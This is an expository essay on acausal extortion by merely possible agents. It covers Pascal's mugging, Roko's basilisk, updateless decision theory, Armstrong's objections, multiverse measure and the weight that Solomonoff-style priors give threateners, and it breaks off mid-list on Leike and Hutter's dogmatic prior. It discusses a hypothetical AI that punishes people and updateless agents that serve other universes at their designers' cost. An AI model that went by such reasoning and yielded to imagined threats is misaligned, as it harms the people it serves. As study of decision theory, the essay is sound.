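# Extortion by merely possible agents and how much weight a prior gives them

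## What it means for a merely possible agent to make a threat

Acausal extortion, a problem in decision theory, is a threat that works without contact between the parties. The victim obeys only because it reasons that some agent would punish refusal. This threatener is usually a merely possible agent, one that the victim can describe but has no evidence of. It may exist in our world, in a remote part of a multiverse, or nowhere. Whether such an agent can give anyone a reason to act depends largely on how much probability the victim should assign to its existence before looking at any evidence.

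### Threats with and without contact

An ordinary threat reaches its victim as a message. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the word "threat" covers only claims made to motivate the recipient. *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, published by E-International Relations, lists Robert Nozick's stricter conditions for coercion: the threatener must intend the victim to realise that there is a threat, the victim must know of it, and the threatener's words or deeds must be part of the victim's reason for giving way. A ransom note meets these conditions through ordinary cause and effect, because the kidnapper writes it and the family reads it.

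In acausal extortion, the threatener adopts a policy of punishing those who refuse, tells nobody, and relies on the victim to work out the policy. This would hardly count as coercion on Nozick's list, since none of the threatener's words or deeds reach the victim. The victim's choice may still look the same as in ordinary extortion. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) write in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a blackmailer needs the victim to believe that harm will follow if and only if the victim refuses. This condition leaves open where the belief came from, so someone who could reach it by thought alone, with good grounds, would be as exposed as someone who had read it in a letter.

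The idea of extortion by merely possible agents grew out of acausal trade. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Acausal trade* defines such trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no means of communicating and no direct evidence that the other exists. Extortion replaces the benefit with a penalty. In both cases, an agent has to guess how probable its counterpart is. This is difficult because, as a commenter under the LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* put it, you know nothing about the partner except what you can deduce from your own model of the wider universe.

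### Expected utility, priors and weight

Most of the argument takes place inside expected utility theory. The utility of an outcome is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability given that act:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

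The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, walking dry without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

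The probabilities in such a sum usually stand for degrees of belief. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it takes its evidence into account, and the weight of a hypothesis is the number that the prior gives it. A walker can look at the sky. Nobody can look at a merely possible threatener, so its weight has to come almost entirely from the prior, and people disagree about which prior to use. (The candidate that comes up most often here, the Solomonoff prior, is a prior over computer programs in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight.)

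*Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), a companion entry in the same encyclopedia, lists four main challenges to expected utility theory, including unbounded value and imprecise probabilities. Acausal extortion raises both, because the penalty may have no upper limit and it is hard to see how anyone could assign a precise probability to an imagined alien.

### Where the debate came from

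On October 19, 2007, Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, published the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. It imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger claims that our world is a simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The story is almost certainly false, but the number of deaths in a threat can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks, so an agent that simply multiplies the two will pay. Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay, but admitted he had no satisfactory account of why not. *Pascal's mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, turned the case into a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are finite and Pascal hands over his wallet.

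Both muggers speak to their victims in person, so their threats are causal. Acausal threats entered the discussion in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko wrote about a future superintelligent AI built to carry out humanity's idealised values. Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about risks to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this would have an incentive to donate before the AI existed. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put the hearer at risk. According to the wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, other users broadly rejected the argument, while Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made it famous.

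*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, points out that Roko was arguing against ever building an AI of this kind, not for giving money to its builders. Popular retellings often get this backwards. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that about once a month the forum's moderators meet a new user distressed by the idea.

### An alien in another branch

Roko's AI lies in our own future, and people alive today might help to build it or prevent it. A later LessWrong question, *Is acausal extortion possible?*, describes a case without even that link. It assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality.

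In one such branch, an alien controls a superintelligent AI. The alien has the AI simulate other branches and, in one of the simulations, notices a person who is thinking about exactly this possibility. The alien decides that unless this person performs some act X, the AI will run arbitrarily many copies of them and torture the copies for an arbitrarily long time. Because the copies have the same experiences as the person, the person cannot tell whether they are the original on Earth or a copy inside the alien's machine, and is supposed to do X in case they are a copy.

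The asker leaves X open. It might be building a machine that would serve the alien's goals on Earth, which would at least give the alien something to gain. The asker chose an alien as the threatener on the grounds that a human cannot simulate a superintelligence well enough to predict what it would do, but might manage to model a mind nearer to the human level. This helps less than it seems to, because the modeller may know nothing about the alien's mind even if it is simple enough to model.

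### Three places a threatener might be

A threatener may exist in our own world, now or in the future, as Roko's AI would. Whether such an agent exists or will exist is an ordinary factual question that evidence could in principle settle.

The alien belongs to a remote part of a multiverse. Two agents can be permanently out of touch because they are in separate quantum branches or, as *Acausal trade* mentions, because they are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. The asker says that if many-worlds is true, the alien exists with probability 1, because everything possible happens somewhere. Even if that is right, it may settle very little. Somewhere in such a multiverse, lightning also strikes the same person on every birthday, and people don't plan for that. A decision should depend on the alien's measure, which is the share of the multiverse made up of worlds where the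 alien exists.

Weight, which is a fact about an agent's beliefs, is easily confused with measure, which is a fact about the world. Suppose someone is 50% confident in many-worlds and certain that, if it is true, aliens of this kind control one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of the whole. They are at least 50% confident that the alien exists somewhere, but their expected utility calculation should use half of 10<sup>-30</sup>. The asker accepts that the measure may be extremely low and relies on the copies to make up for it, since an alien who runs enough of them might account for a large part of the situations the victim could be in.

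Last, the threatener may be only a possibility that the victim's prior once allowed for, existing on no planet, in no branch and at no future time. One kind of agent would not automatically dismiss such a threat, although common sense does, since an agent that exists nowhere punishes nobody.

### Causal and updateless agents

A causal agent follows causal decision theory, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises as choosing the action with the best causal effect. If such an agent is sure that it is the original on Earth, the alien gives it no reason to do anything, because its actions there have no effects in other branches. It has reason to worry only to the extent that it might be one of the copies.

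An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, and keeps to it even after learning which world it is in. A policy is a complete plan of what to do upon each possible observation. Wei Dai first described the theory on LessWrong in August 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues for it on the grounds that an agent that selects whole policies can always imitate one that reacts to its observations one at a time, but not the reverse.

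The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* uses a theft to show how causal and updateless agents differ. A woman vows to hunt down and beat a man if he steals from her, and he steals something small. A causal agent in her place would let it go, since revenge would leave her worse off and wouldn't undo the theft. An updateless agent would carry out the vow, provided that people rarely steal from those known to carry out such vows, because she would then seldom have to take revenge and the policy would do her more good than harm.

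Roko's argument depends on a threatener of the second sort. *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob and knows his source code exactly. Bob is programmed to do things Alice dislikes unless she left him a large sum of money. If Bob is a causal agent, the threat fails, because her choice is already in the past when he exists, so punishing her would waste resources, and Alice can see this from his code. An updateless Bob might still punish her, and so might have leverage over her before he exists.

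Updateless reasoning can make an agent's threats credible, but it can also make the agent a poor target for threats. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out a closely related theory and apply it to Fiona, an agent who has just received a blackmail demand. When Fiona considers refusing, she imagines a world in which agents who reason as she does refuse. A blackmailer who could predict this would not have made a demand, so in the world she imagines she was never blackmailed, and she therefore refuses.

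It also explains why a threatener that exists nowhere is not ruled out by definition. An updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior, which gives some weight to the possibility that the threatener exists.

### When complying would pay

Let the cost be what the victim gives up by doing X, and the penalty what the victim loses if punishment comes. Then

EU(comply) = −cost − P(punishment, if I comply) × penalty

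EU(refuse) = −P(punishment, if I refuse) × penalty

Complying comes out ahead only if

[P(punishment, if I refuse) − P(punishment, if I comply)] × penalty > cost

Causal and updateless agents can both use this rule, but they interpret "if I refuse" differently. A causal agent considers the effects of one act, while an updateless agent considers the prospects of a whole policy. On either reading, only the difference between the probability of torture if I refuse and the probability if I do X matters. An alien that tortures everybody therefore gives nobody a reason to do X. Other possible agents who would punish X itself raise the second probability and so shrink the difference. The asker objects that this reply leaves the victim facing torture either way, which may be true but is not a reason to do X.

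The probability of punishment after a refusal is a product of four factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. The threatener exists. For a threatener elsewhere in a multiverse, its measure goes here.
2. It models the victim, closely enough to tell who would comply and who would not.
3. It makes the threat, given what it expects the victim's policy to be.
4. It carries the threat out when the victim refuses.

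The alien scenario supports these four factors unevenly. Many-worlds is supposed to account for existence, and the AI's simulations of other branches are supposed to account for the modelling. For the third factor, the asker argues that no human can commit to refusing with complete certainty. The scenario simply assumes the fourth, that the alien resolves to punish, without explaining why it would use the computing power once the victim had refused and there was nothing left to win.

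To illustrate how the factors interact, suppose the alien exists with probability 1 in 1,000 and, if it exists, models the victim with probability 1 in 100. If it expects compliance, it makes the threat 1 time in 10. It punishes half of those who refuse and, through error or spite, a tenth of those who comply.

| | Victim complies | Victim refuses, and the alien expected compliance | Victim refuses, and the alien foresaw it |
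| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exists | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Models the victim | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Makes the threat | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| Punishes | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of punishment | 1 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million |

In the first two columns, complying lowers the probability of punishment by 4 in 10 million. If X takes a day's work and the penalty is as bad as losing a million days, complying saves 0.4 of a day on average, which is less than the day it takes, so the victim should refuse. Complying breaks even at a penalty of 2.5 million days. At ten million, it saves four days on average and still takes only one. The larger penalty changes the decision even though nothing about the alien is any more likely, and imagining a larger penalty takes no effort.

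In the last column, the alien foresees which victims would refuse and threatens them only 1 time in 1,000, so a policy of refusing carries a lower probability of punishment than a policy of complying. The difference in the rule is now negative, and no penalty, however large, can make complying the better policy. How much rarer threats must become for this to happen depends on the other numbers. Here, a fivefold drop, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, makes the two policies equally risky. With any smaller drop, a large enough penalty still favours complying.

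So a lot depends on the asker's remark about commitment. If people refuse unreliably, and some of their many copies give in, threatening them still has a positive expected value for the alien, "however small", and the drop might be slight. But the alien also uses resources to simulate whole branches and run the copies, and a gain that small may not justify using them.

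## Whether an agent that does not exist can threaten one that does

Suppose the victim learns that the alien exists nowhere, in this branch or any other. A causal agent would stop worrying, while an updateless agent might go on obeying. The two disagree about whether an agent should ever honour a bargain, or give in to a threat, when the other party never existed.

### Armstrong's test of profit

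In a June 2017 post titled *Acausal trade: universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late*, Stuart Armstrong argued against the idea that agents should behave as if they had all joined one trade agreement before any of them existed, when they knew only a prior over the values that possible agents might have. He thinks the case for this only superficially resembles the case for preferring updateless agents to causal ones. The case for updateless agents shows how an agent could gain by deciding differently, but an existing agent gains nothing from a deal with agents that don't exist. Armstrong discusses only trade, and some of his results change if we apply his argument to threats.

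Armstrong starts from Newcomb's problem. Omega, a very reliable predictor, sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would leave the transparent one alone. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, since nothing it does now can change what is inside. It nearly always gets $1,000, while players who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1,000,000. Armstrong finds it especially damning that causal decision theory is unstable here. A causal agent that expected to meet Omega would rewrite itself beforehand into an agent that takes only the opaque box, because it would then get more money.

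*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a version of this that involves a threat, called Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million will stop it from activating. The researcher will deploy it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that uses causal decision theory pays once the virus is in place, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus, but would not deploy it against an agent that would refuse to pay. So an agent can again profit by changing how it decides, this time by becoming one that refuses.

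The prediction has to be very good for this to work when the threatened damage is large. Fiona, the blackmail victim in *Functional Decision Theory*, can pay $1,000 or suffer a loss of $1,000,000, and the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusing therefore costs her $900 on average, against a certain $1,000 for paying, so she refuses. At any error rate above 0.1% she should pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost her only $110 on average.)

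### The counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem and in both blackmail cases, the other party is real and the agent's way of deciding affects how much money it ends up with. Armstrong's next case removes the second of these features. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines that Omega tosses a fair coin, reports that it landed tails, and asks you for $100. Omega adds that if the coin had landed heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega never lies. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays is worth

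0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being the sort who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just makes you $100 poorer. Some readers will want to say that another version of them, in a branch where the coin landed heads, collects the money. Nesov blocks this by making the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in almost all quantum branches. He also stipulates that you will never see Omega again, which rules out paying for the sake of a reputation.

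Armstrong agrees that an agent that thought about this game in advance would turn itself into the kind that pays. But an agent that first thinks of it when Omega announces tails can no longer profit, and he says it should not ignore what it knows. He then replaces the coin toss with arithmetic. Suppose Omega's offer depended on whether 17 × 19 is 323. You could commit yourself in the moment before you work out the product, but it seems clearly better to check.

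A threatening Omega would say that it tossed a coin and that, on heads, it would have fined you $10,000 unless you were someone who pays $100 after tails. The coin landed tails, so it asks you for $100. Before the toss, committing to pay costs $50 on average and avoids an average loss of $5,000, so an agent that knew in advance that it would have to play would commit. By Armstrong's reasoning, an agent that learns of the game only after tails is already safe from the fine and should keep its money.

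An agent that would refuse to pay misses a gift in Nesov's game, but it might never have to play the threatening game if Omega picks its victims by predicting who will pay. An agent with time to prepare might therefore commit itself to refusing, as in the blackmail cases.

LessWrong users have also discussed a symmetrical mugging, which makes a better case for paying than Nesov's does. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then hands over $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that cares about the outcome that didn't happen makes $9,900 every time, and one that doesn't makes nothing. So what you would do in a situation that never arises can decide how much money you have in the real one. But this requires a real Omega to check what you would have done, and if the victim knows there is no threatener, there is nobody to do that.

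### Insurance that arrives too late

An agent can prepare for many games it might one day play, but it cannot prepare before it exists. Armstrong writes that "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." In his example, Omega tells you there was a 50-50 chance that someone else would have been born in your place, with radically different values that you consider stupid, and Armstrong asks whether you should now do anything to further those values. If Omega had simulated both candidates before either existed and let them negotiate, they might have struck a deal, because each simulation would have gained by agreeing. But you already exist, so you would not gain by agreeing at any point in your life.

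Now suppose Omega tells you that there was a 50-50 chance of a threatener being born, and that it would have tormented you unless you were the sort of person who does X even when the threatener is absent. The threatener was not born. You have lived your whole life in a world without it, so doing X has never been able to protect you from it.

This argument gives someone who does not already honour such demands a good reason not to start. It is less persuasive for an agent that someone built to be updateless. Armstrong points out that an agent outside the pre-existence deal would never want to change its mind and join. But an agent already inside, judging by its original prior, would see no reason to leave either. He replies that humans are not idealised agents of this kind and need not build any, but this does not give an idealised agent already in the deal a reason to leave.

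The argument is also limited to threateners that the agent knows do not exist. Nobody knows this about the alien in another branch or about an AI that someone may build later, so the argument does not cover them.

### Where Armstrong allows exceptions

If you cannot tell whether you are the original or one of the simulations that negotiate beforehand, agreeing may benefit you. The alien scenario relies on the same uncertainty, since its victim might be a copy inside the alien's machine. But a threatener that runs such copies exists, as does its computer, so the threat comes from a real agent outside the simulation.

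Armstrong also allows for a large network of agents who are committed to the pre-existence agreement and enforce it on others. In the case of threats, these enforcers would be real agents who punish people for defying agents that don't exist. A victim would have good reason to fear the enforcers if they existed, but the threat would then come mainly from them rather than from the nonexistent agent.

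His last exception is modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real. Armstrong thinks that if it is true, and if we care about what happens in worlds where we never existed, we would want to make deals with their inhabitants. He considers this ordinary acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of our own world that we can never affect. Both conditions matter for threats. A threatener in another world can only hurt people in that world, so a victim who cares about nobody there has nothing to lose.

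### Paying a threatener that the agent knows is not there

The opposing view comes from updateless decision theory, which also applies to problems that don't involve Omega. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice holds a high or a low card, which she may show to Bob, and she wants him to think it is low. Showing a low card would convince him, but if she always does this, Bob can infer that her card is high whenever she shows nothing. An updateless Alice can keep her low cards hidden, which leaves her worse off each time her card is low but protects her when it is high. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging.

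The same reasoning can make an agent give in to a threatener that it knows does not exist. Suppose an agent's prior gives a weight of 99% to a world with no threatener and 1% to a world with one. The threatener wants the agent to do X in both worlds, and it inflicts a penalty of 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would fail to do X in either one. The agent loses 50 in each world where it does X, and it learns which world it is in before it chooses.

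| Policy | Expected cost of doing X | Expected penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do X in both worlds | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Do X only if the threatener exists | 0.5 | 100 | 100.5 |
| Never do X | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under the prior, complying means giving up 50 to avoid losing 100, so the updateless agent adopts that policy. It then learns for certain that no threatener exists, but still gives up the 50. An agent that updated on this evidence would keep the 50, since the penalty can no longer happen.

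The argument depends on the assumption that the threatener reacts to what the agent would do in the other world. Suppose it reacted only to conduct in its own world. Then the policy in the second row, which is to comply if the agent meets the threatener and otherwise do nothing, would lose the agent 0.5 and bring no penalty. That is better than any other policy in the table, and an updateless agent can follow it as easily as any other agent can.

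This assumes a lot about a threatener. It has to predict how the agent would behave in circumstances that never arise in the threatener's own world. It also has to want X done in a world where it does not live, so it must care about places that are unreal to it. Armstrong's other posts, on barriers to trade, discuss what a threatener has to know and gain, but it already seems unlikely that many agents would care so much about worlds they are not in.

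The table also assumes that the threatener makes its threat whatever the agent's policy is. If it threatens fewer than half of the agents who would refuse, the agent does better by never doing X. Even if the threat doesn't depend on the agent's policy, the agent should refuse when the prior gives the threatener a weight below 0.5%, because the expected penalty is then less than 50.

Armstrong and the updateless agent can agree on every number in the table but disagree about whose 1% it is. If the agent really was once unsure whether the threatener existed, it might have gained by committing itself then, and Armstrong accepts such early commitments. If the 1% belongs to a prior that the agent never consciously held, there was no such time, and the question is why a formal starting point should outrank what the agent now knows. *Embedded Agency* adds the practical difficulty that the theory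 only makes sense if the agent's earlier self can foresee all possible situations. An agent that first thinks of the alien today has no earlier opinion about it to follow.

### A tax paid to other universes

Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of idealised learning agents, objects to relying permanently on the prior. An agent that updates can recover from a poor prior as evidence gradually corrects it, but an updateless agent keeps acting on the poor prior. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth notes that, on the strongest version of the theory, an agent should honour the commitments it would have made before it was created, in case other agents reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would have known only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason. If the agent is also updateless about logic and mathematics,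 an early arithmetic mistake may lead it to follow a stupid strategy for ever.

In July 2025 Wyeth stated the objection from the standpoint of someone building an agent. He describes updatelessness as, in effect, acausal bargaining. An updateless agent gives things up in this universe to gain benefits in universes that its designers know are not theirs, and Wyeth calls what it gives up a tax. Even if such an agent grew powerful enough to bear this tax, he would count it as a failure of alignment, because its designers care about this universe and would bear the losses from its loyalty to others. He compares the problem to the malign prior argument, which he has written about separately. Wyeth has bargains in mind, but the same reasoning would lead an agent like the one in the table to give in to threats, whatever it learned about the world.

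Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would want to stop updating for the purposes of future decisions, but he sees no strong reason for it to disregard what it has already learned. In his example, Omega tosses a coin. On tails it offers $10, and on heads it offers $1,000 to anyone who would have turned down the $10. Anyone who hears of this before the toss should plan to turn down the $10. Taking the $10 seems best to him if the person already knows that the coin landed tails, though he calls the question subtle. He also asks what happens if Omega keeps coming back to demand another $10 over the same toss, which is an even more awkward question when Omega is an extortionist. He advises anyone tempted by the theory to apply it from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they adopt it. On that advice, a person who is already sure that a threatener does not exist has no need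 to give in to it.

Others consider trade with the non-existent normal. A LessWrong commenter had defended it earlier, in a discussion of whether civilisations could insure one another against disaster. Someone buying insurance cares about how things actually turn out, so they might insist on partners who exist. An agent that values resources linearly, so that each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last, cares only about the average outcome. It can accept a high risk that its partner never existed if the terms are generous enough to compensate. The commenter expects such terms to be common, because some possible agents badly want to avoid ending up with very little and will give up unusually large amounts of resources for protection, and because anyone willing to deal with the non-existent has more offers to choose from.

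This is a reasonable answer to Wyeth if the agent's prior is sound, and it shows that the payments need not be a mistake by the agent's own standards. It does much less to justify giving in to extortion. Generous terms make the risk of trade worth taking, and a threatener offers none. At best, its victim ends up 50 worse off than if the threatener had never been possible. An agent could therefore welcome trade with non-existent partners and still have a policy of ignoring threats from them. That policy would be better than paying if the threateners would foresee it and make few threats as a result.

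### If every possible threatener exists

So far we have assumed that the threatener does not exist, but under the philosopher David Lewis's modal realism, any threatener that could have existed does exist, in a world we can never reach. Lewis held that other possible worlds exist as concretely as ours does. On his view, calling our world "actual" only means that it is the one we are in, much as "here" picks out wherever the speaker is.

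Physics offers a partial substitute. Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, distinguishes four levels of multiverse. Level I is space itself, if space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly. Everything that could have happened here then happens somewhere, and Tegmark estimates that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10<sup>10<sup>29</sup></sup> metres away. Level II adds regions with different physical constants, and Level III adds the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics. Level IV contains every mathematical structure, each a universe with its own laws. Tegmark developed the Level IV idea in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), and in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) he says that mathematical structures need no creator because "they just exist".

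Level I, which Tegmark considers fairly uncontroversial, already contains any threatener that our laws of physics allow. Level IV contains any threatener that someone could describe in consistent mathematics. The victim learns almost nothing from the existence of such a threatener, since agents that punish obedience and agents that reward defiance exist too. Each kind's share of the whole is what counts, as with the alien in another branch.

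Cosmologists already judge theories by the share of regions that would match what we observe. Tegmark's example is the theory that space has the curvature of an "open" universe, which they reject because the hot and cold spots in the oldest light we can see are the wrong size. If the theory were true, fewer than one region in a thousand would show spots like ours by chance, so cosmologists rule it out at 99.9% confidence. They can do this only because the theory comes with a measure over regions, and Tegmark warns that nobody has yet found one for some multiverse theories.

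The 1% in the table can now stand for the threatener's measure instead of a belief about whether it exists. The arithmetic doesn't change, and a strictly causal agent still refuses, but more kinds of agent have reason to comply. An agent that updates fully and knows that its own world contains no threatener can no longer dismiss the penalty as imaginary, since it falls on a real counterpart elsewhere. If the agent cares about that counterpart and treats the threatener's prediction as depending on its own choice, it will do X for much the same reasons as the updateless agent.

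All this assumes that probabilities such as 1% mean something when applied to whole worlds. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four things they might mean.

| What is real | What a world's number stands for | Wei Dai's difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One world | My belief that it is the real one | Nothing explains why that world gets to be real |
| All worlds | My belief that I am in it | Before any evidence I have no reason to favour one world, yet the numbers can't all be equal |
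| All worlds, to different degrees | How real it is | The degrees look arbitrary |
| All worlds | How much I care about it | The amounts look arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be |

On the first reading, anyone who updates can ignore the threat after learning that the threatener's world is not the real one. On the second and third, the threatener exists, and the 1% is its share or its degree of reality. Wei Dai leans towards the fourth, which he thinks fits updateless decision theory well. The 1% then measures how much the victim cares about the threatener's world, and the threatener has leverage only to that extent.

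Wyeth doubts that the mathematical multiverse is a real object. He suspects that people treat a tool for reasoning about this universe as something that exists outside it, and he expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete those that divide their attention. This is a fair challenge to Level IV, but it doesn't apply to Level I, which requires only a great deal more space.

The fourth reading seems to give a victim an easy escape, which is to stop caring about worlds with threateners in them. A commenter under Wei Dai's post asked roughly why, if the numbers are up to us, we shouldn't choose ones on which everything turns out as we wish. The reply was that people don't care only about the worlds where things go well for them, and that they don't adopt such numbers for the same reason they don't rewrite their values to make every outcome infinitely good.

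## How much weight different priors give to threateners

A weight of 1% made the arithmetic easy, but nobody has a reason to choose that number for an imagined threatener. The main candidate priors give the same threatener weights that differ by factors of more than 10<sup>100</sup>, and under some versions its threat is almost certain.

### Equal weights

The simplest proposal is to list every agent one can conceive of and give each the same weight. In a LessWrong thread on acausal extortion, a commenter argued that anyone willing to deal with imagined agents has to consider all of them, since there is no evidence to favour any. The commenter took 10<sup>100</sup> as a modest length for the list and supposed that each threatener chooses from an equally long list of possible victims. A given threatener then has a weight of 10<sup>-100</sup> and picks a given victim with a probability of 10<sup>-100</sup>.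 Multiplying these gives 10<sup>-200</sup>, so a day's work would be worthwhile only to avoid a penalty at least as bad as losing 10<sup>200</sup> days. The commenter concluded that even a moment's thought about such an agent isn't worthwhile.

The person who started the thread replied that this works only if all possible deals are equally likely, and saw no reason to assume they are. For example, a future AI on Earth would be on the same planet as its victim, so it would not have to find them among all conceivable minds.

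Equal weights also have problems unrelated to threats. The answer depends on how one draws up the list. If "an AI that wants to exist" is a single entry, its weight is 10<sup>-100</sup>. Splitting that entry into a million versions that differ only in the colour of the AI's casing raises the total a millionfold, although nobody has learned anything. Equal weights are also impossible if the list is infinite, because any equal weight above zero would make the total exceed 1. Schmidhuber raised this objection in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) to Tegmark, who had once suggested giving every mathematical structure the same weight.

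Worse, an agent that gives equal weight to every complete history of the world can never learn. Suppose it records each day as a 1 if the sun rises and a 0 if it doesn't, and gives equal weight to all possible records of the same length. After 10,000 sunrises, the record that continues with a 1 still has the same weight as the one that continues with a 0, so the agent gives the sun an even chance of rising tomorrow. Such an agent can dismiss the threatener, but only by ignoring all its past observations.

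So a usable prior has to give some hypotheses more weight than others. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the weights must eventually fall, because at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. This doesn't determine how far down the list a threatener belongs.

### Program length and the Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a hypothesis's rank should depend on the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. The programs run on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer given the right instructions. Each hypothesis is a program that prints, as a string of bits, everything the agent will ever observe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin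 tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record.

The Solomonoff prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = sum over programs p that print x of 2<sup>-length(p)</sup>

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) also describes M(x) as the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when fed the results of fair coin tosses. This brings back equal weights at the level of the tosses, since all sequences of the same length are equally likely. Short programs get more weight because fewer tosses have to match them. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a particular 20-bit program has a chance of about 1 in a million.

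If adding a hidden threatener to a program for the ordinary world takes 100 more bits, the threatener's weight relative to the ordinary world is 2<sup>-100</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup>. The extra bits have to specify what X is, when the threatener punishes and what the penalty is. The relative weight is around 10<sup>170</sup> times the figure that came from equal weights, but it depends heavily on the number of bits. At eight bits a letter, 100 bits are only enough for a dozen letters of text. If the threat took 1,000 bits, its relative weight would be about 10<sup>-301</sup>, far below the equal-weights figure.

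Small differences in program length matter when two threats compete. If a threatener that punishes people for not doing X has a program 10 bits shorter than one that punishes people for doing X, the first is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely. With equal penalties, the counter-threat would then offset less than a thousandth of the threat. The actual gap is hard to estimate. For a bare rule it might be a bit or two, because changing "punish unless" to "punish if" hardly lengthens a program. It could be larger if the program has to derive the punishment from an agent's goals.

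The prior charges for describing a world, and a short description can produce a very large world. Schmidhuber points out that an extremely short program can run every computable universe in turn, although most of these universes need very long programs when described individually. Somewhere in its output are all the threateners that a computer could simulate. Their existence therefore costs few bits, and most of the cost lies in specifying which of the countless observers is the one whose experiences the program should print. (The malign prior argument, on which agents inside simple hypothetical universes could steer the predictions of anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior, depends on how this cost works out.)

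### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Someone could design a universal machine with a one-letter command that means "punish anyone who fails to do X", and on that machine the threat would be among the simplest hypotheses.

Defenders of the prior can appeal to the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so changing machines changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that this constant can matter. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks toward zero as strings get longer, but for any particular string, we can find two machines that give it complexities as far apart as we like.

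Suppose that two machines can each imitate the other with a 200-bit translator. The length of the shortest program for a given world can then differ by up to 200 bits between them. If a world with the threat takes 100 bits more than the ordinary world on the first machine, the theorem still allows it to take 100 bits fewer on the second. The threatener would then be about 10<sup>30</sup> times as probable as its absence under the second machine's prior.

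### Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior

A bad choice of machine has a limited effect on an agent that only makes predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the observations follow a fixed computable rule, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. They then prove that no such limit holds for an agent that also acts.

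Their agent is AIXI, which no real computer could run. Hutter introduced it in 2000, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It keeps a weight for every environment that a program can describe and updates these weights based on what it observes. It picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

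Leike and Hutter build what they call a dogmatic prior in four steps:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always do X".
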